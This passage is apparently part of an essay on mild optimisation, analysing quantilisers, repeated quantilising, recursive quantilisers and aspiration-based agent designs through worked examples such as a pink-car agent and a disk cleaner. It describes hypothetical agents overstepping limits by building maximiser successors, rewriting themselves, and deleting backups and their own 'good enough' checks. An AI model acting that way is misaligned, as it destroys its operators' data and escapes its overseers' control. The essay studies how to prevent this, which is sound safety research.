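"Avoid" is a little strong, because in the table the chance of becoming a maximiser rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. That is the largest increase the limit allows, and it happens because becoming a maximiser ranks near the top. The ranking doesn't penalise maximisers, so all the protection comes from how rarely the people behind the base distribution build them. If they built one 5% of the time, and those maximisers ranked above everything else, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 would build one every time.

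The designer can also lose the protection by making q too small. With q at two in a million, the pink-car agent keeps only the actions of seizing every car and becoming a maximiser.

The limit applies to good outcomes as well as harmful ones. If a person has a one in a million chance of curing a disease with any single plan, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. A long-run version of this problem appears on LessWrong. If good outcomes in the distant future are very improbable as things stand, a quantiliser would seem to choose policies that don't achieve them.

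MIRI mentions a further weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, each ordinary plan might do 100 units of good and 100 units of hidden harm, which cancel out. With q = 0.1, the limit on harm is ten times that harm, or 1,000 units, and nothing guarantees that the agent will keep all the good. Limiting harm to a multiple of what ordinary plans do is useful only when ordinary plans do little harm.

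### The cleaner in ordinary company

Minimising disk usage is a normal aim for a program. Suppose that 30 per cent of the cleaners that programmers write have no stopping point. With q at 0.01, the upper bound on the chance of installing such a cleaner is 100 times 30 per cent, or 3,000 per cent, so the bound does not constrain the chance at all. Whether such a cleaner is installed then depends on the ranking.

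- If the utility function registers the damage that the unlimited cleaner does, cleaners with a stopping point rank higher. They make up 70 per cent of the base distribution, so they more than fill the top 1 per cent, and the agent always installs one of them.
- If the damage comes too late to affect the utility function, the two kinds tie, and the agent installs the unlimited cleaner 30 per cent of the time, just as the programmers do.
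- If the extra free space makes a pink car even slightly more likely, the unlimited cleaners fill the top 1 per cent, and the agent always installs one.

A quantiliser improves on the threshold rule by ranking a plan worth 0.99 above one worth 0.96. But its guarantee covers only things that are rare in the base distribution, so it doesn't cover hard-optimising subroutines, which are common.

The designer could make the cleaner itself a quantiliser that ranks deletion plans by the space they free. Suppose an ordinary administrator keeps everything 40 per cent of the time, deletes only the caches 55 per cent of the time, and deletes the logs and backups as well the remaining 5 per cent of the time. The cleaner then deletes the backups half the time if q is 0.1, and 10 per cent of the time if q is 0.5. So even mild optimisation is risky when the score is narrow and the harmful plan is only moderately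 unusual.

### Quantilising again and again

A quantiliser's output is itself a distribution over actions, so another quantiliser can use it as a base. If both use the same utility function, the second keeps the best part of what was already the best part. Three rounds at q = 0.1 keep the top tenth of the top tenth of the top tenth, which is the same as one round at

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The pink-car agent shows how the probabilities move.

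| Rounds at q = 0.1 | Spray one car | Spray three cars | Become a maximiser | Seize every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49998 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After six rounds, q is effectively one in a million, and the agent seizes every car with certainty. This matters for self-modification because a successor might well treat its maker's behaviour as normal. If each generation quantilises from the previous one's output, the line ends up maximising, even though every agent in it has the same mild-looking q. To prevent this, every descendant has to quantilise from the original base distribution.

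Quantilising each step of a task separately causes a different problem. For example, three steps might be harmless alone but together start a dangerous program. If each has a base probability of 1 in 100, all three happen together with a base probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If each step ranks highly, an agent that quantilises at every step with q = 0.1 takes each with a probability of 1 in 10, and all three with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the base probability. An agent that quantilised whole sequences with q = 0.1 would take the dangerous one with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the base probability.

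Taylor herself found poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilisation. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy (2018) extended quantilisation to an agent that makes many decisions in a world with finitely many states. She found an efficient algorithm for computing the agent's policy and concluded that quantilising is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. Her approach generalises repeated quantilising, assuming that costs at different steps are independent. The three steps violate that assumption, because each has no cost unless the other two also happen.

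### Does a quantiliser remain a quantiliser?

LessWrong presents the quantiliser as possible progress towards reflectively stable mild optimisation, because a quantiliser "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it modifies itself. Both claims are correct, though they sound contradictory, because they are about different things.

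Unlike a satisficer, a quantiliser builds a maximiser at most 1/q times as often as a person would. But the same limit applies to every unusual successor, including another quantiliser. If a person is equally unlikely to build either, the agent is at least as likely to build the maximiser, because the maximiser gets more expected utility and so ranks higher.

Usually the agent builds neither and stays as it is. It remains a quantiliser because its base distribution describes people, who rarely rewrite their own minds, not because its rule favours quantilisers. If the base distribution described software engineers who replace their programs every week, the agent would replace its own program too, and the ranking would favour replacements that optimised harder.

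A stronger argument, also from LessWrong, treats quantilising as a way of preparing for the worst. Suppose an opponent can attach hidden costs to actions, as long as a draw from the base distribution has an expected cost of at most 0.001. If an agent always takes one action with a base probability of one in a million, the opponent can put the whole cost on that action, and the agent incurs a cost of 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 spreads its choices, so its expected cost is at most 0.1. It is the best response to this opponent, and so, according to LessWrong, a quantiliser will actively avoid narrowing down the future too much, even to reach outcomes with very high utility.

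An agent that worked out this worst case for everything it and its successors would ever do would have a good reason not to become a maximiser, since a maximiser concentrates on a single plan. LessWrong's argument is right about such an agent, but the agent would need a base distribution over entire futures, which is much harder to supply than one over next actions. A quantiliser can also be a short program that ranks actions, discards all but the top fraction and draws one at random from those left, without reasoning about an opponent. Such a program judges a possible successor only by its expected utility and base probability, so Demski and Garrabrant's objection is right about it.

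### Letting quantilisers choose their successors

Demski has explored what happens when quantilisers deliberately produce better versions of themselves. He wanted a system in which no fixed function ultimately determines what counts as good, because people will probably get any such function wrong. *Recursive Quantilizers II* sets out a scheme in which people supply a starting distribution over question-answering systems and a starting way to score them. Quantilising then produces a better distribution. The next round draws two systems from it independently, asks one for a new scoring function and the other for a new safe distribution, and quantilises with those. The process continues until another round changes nothing. No system ever scores itself, so a different system always has the chance to spot its mistakes.

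Demski doubts that this would be safe. If a draw from the starting distribution has a probability c of leading to catastrophe, quantilising raises that probability to at most c/q. Each further round divides this limit by q, so with c at one in a million and q at 0.1, the limit reaches 100 per cent after six rounds.

A better limit might exist if each round also improved the system's ability to recognise catastrophes. Demski suggests requiring every new system to have, for example, half the chance of catastrophe of the one before. In that case the total risk would be at most

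r + r/2 + r/4 + … = 2r

where r is the risk in the first round, however many rounds followed. The difficulty is that earlier systems have to estimate the risk of later ones. As Demski says, one bad risk evaluation in the chain can itself become a catastrophe.

An ordinary quantiliser relies on random actions being mostly harmless, but randomly chosen values may not be. A poor scoring function leads to a poor system, which then supplies the scoring function or the safe distribution for the next round, and nothing corrects the error. Demski also argues that for every system with the values people want, there are probably many equally coherent systems with other values. If one starting system in a million has the wanted values and one in 1,000 would be a catastrophe, q has to be about one in a million to find the right one. The bound c/q is then 1,000, which doesn't limit the risk of catastrophe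 because a probability can't exceed 1.

Demski considers drawing only systems close to the present one, so that quantilising has to improve a good system instead of finding one from scratch. That requires a measure of closeness, and even small changes can be dangerous. For example, a successor might keep the scoring function almost intact but alter it to favour replacing itself later. To detect this, the measure would have to compare the answers of the system's successors, and of their successors. Each extra generation makes it harder to draw suitable candidates. He also suggests that the process should stop when it can't find a system better than all the earlier ones. By the end of the post, he suspects that quantilisers are the wrong starting point.

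A reader who discussed the scheme with Demski thought the property that passes from one version to the next could be much less ambitious. The system might fall back on a safe default in any situation outside an approved list, which people could lengthen over time. It would sometimes fail at tasks because the list was too short. Demski wanted something that could work at any level of ability, while the reader thought it enough to notice when a method stopped working and repair it, provided the system couldn't yet prevent the repair.

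### Passing a target from step to step

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues work on agents that aim at a target and have no preference for exceeding it. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. The algorithm carries this aspiration from step to step, adjusting it as events unfold.

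The adjustment is easiest to see in an invented example. An agent should come home with 10 litres of paint on average. When it reaches the shop, it is equally likely to find plenty of stock or very little. With plenty, it can buy from 6 to 30 litres. With little, it can buy from 2 to 10. The lowest average it can achieve is therefore 4 litres and the highest is 20, and its target lies at a fraction

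(10 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.375

of the way from the lowest to the highest. It now takes the same fraction of whichever range it meets:

- With plenty of stock, it aims for 6 + 0.375 × 24 = 15 litres.
- With little stock, it aims for 2 + 0.375 × 8 = 5 litres.

These average 10. If there are more steps, the agent repeats the calculation with its new target. If it can't buy exactly 15 litres, it can choose at random between a larger and a smaller amount with the right odds. A maximiser would buy 30 litres or 10, for an average of 20.

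Heitzig and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets any feasible target, which in the example means any target from 4 to 20 litres. Like the calculation above, the guarantee depends on knowing how likely each outcome is. If the shop actually had plenty of stock 80 per cent of the time, the agent would bring home 13 litres on average instead of 10.

Adjusting the target solves the problem that Sally the Satisficer had on the game show. She wanted an average of 9 paperclips and would get 8 if she lost the toss, so her target becomes 10 once she has won. She then refuses the first offer and doesn't need to rewrite herself. Had her original target been 8.75, it would become 9.5, and she would toss a coin to decide whether to accept.

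It also removes the reason to avoid information in Armstrong's example. A target of 1/2 lies halfway between the 1/3 an agent averages by always taking the smaller number and the 2/3 it averages by always taking the larger. If the agent then sees 0.8 and 0.9, it aims for 0.85 and again tosses a coin. Both numbers are above 1/2, but the agent doesn't conclude that it has failed, because low pairs on other occasions will balance them.

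### What an exact target leaves open

An aspiration-based agent rejects a maximiser of its own target quantity because the maximiser would overshoot, unless the target is the highest achievable value. It also has less reason to go to extremes than an agent that maximises its chance of making exactly nine paperclips. Only the average matters for its target, so a guaranteed 10 litres and an even chance of 0 or 20 are equally good, and it gains nothing from endless checking.

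The same indifference allows drastic policies. The agent could buy the whole shop and pour most of the paint away, or build a maximiser that has some chance of failing, with the odds set so that the average meets the target. It is no better protected against such policies than the doubly bounded satisficer, and whether it stays mild depends on how it chooses among the policies that meet the target.

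Heitzig and colleagues want the agent to use that freedom to act more safely. A comment on *Aspiration-based designs 2* explains that the agent has more freedom when its target is an interval instead of an exact value. It could, for instance, reject the policies that change its surroundings most, as long as it can still meet its target. The quality of the result then depends on the safety criteria. An agent that pushed one of those criteria as far as possible would be maximising a new narrow score, although having to meet its target would limit how far it could go.

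The disk needs its own target, because a target for the car alone would let the cleaner delete anything as long as the chance of a pink car stayed at the right level. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that meet aspirations for several quantities at once. The pink-car agent might aim for a chance of a pink car between 0.95 and 0.98 and an average of 50 gigabytes in use. A cleaner that minimises disk usage would miss the second target, so the agent would have a reason to reject it that the threshold rule doesn't provide.

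Because both targets apply to averages, the agent could meet them with a harmful lottery. About half the time it would keep everything, at 80 gigabytes. The other half, it would delete the caches, logs, backups and the code that checks for "good enough", leaving 19.9 gigabytes. Its average disk usage would be about 50 gigabytes and its expected utility about 0.975, but it would destroy its backups about half the times it cleaned the disk. Deleting only the caches would leave exactly 50 gigabytes and do no damage, but its expected utility of 0.99 is above the upper limit of the car target. Raising that limit to 0.99 would permit the harmless plan without ruling out the lottery. A target for the worst case, such as never going below 40 gigabytes, would rule the lottery out.

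Somebody still has to choose these limits, and the agent has to apply them to whatever it builds. Passing a target to the next step is fairly easy within the same program. A separate successor would need the same procedure and the same target, and hitting the target on average doesn't by itself require the agent to build a successor with either. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* also forbids the agent to optimise functions of the state of the world alone, and this condition addresses the cleaner more directly than any target does.

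*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports a two-month internship, supervised by Heitzig, that tested agents that have to learn what their actions achieve. The intern adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action, and DQN, a version that uses a neural network. The adapted agents tried to obtain a set expected gain instead of the largest one. The preliminary results were promising in multi-armed bandits, which are tasks where an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown pay-offs. A bandit task doesn't test much of the method, because choosing one option doesn't affect which options come next, so the agent has little need to adjust its target to new circumstances. The agent also has no opportunity to modify itself.
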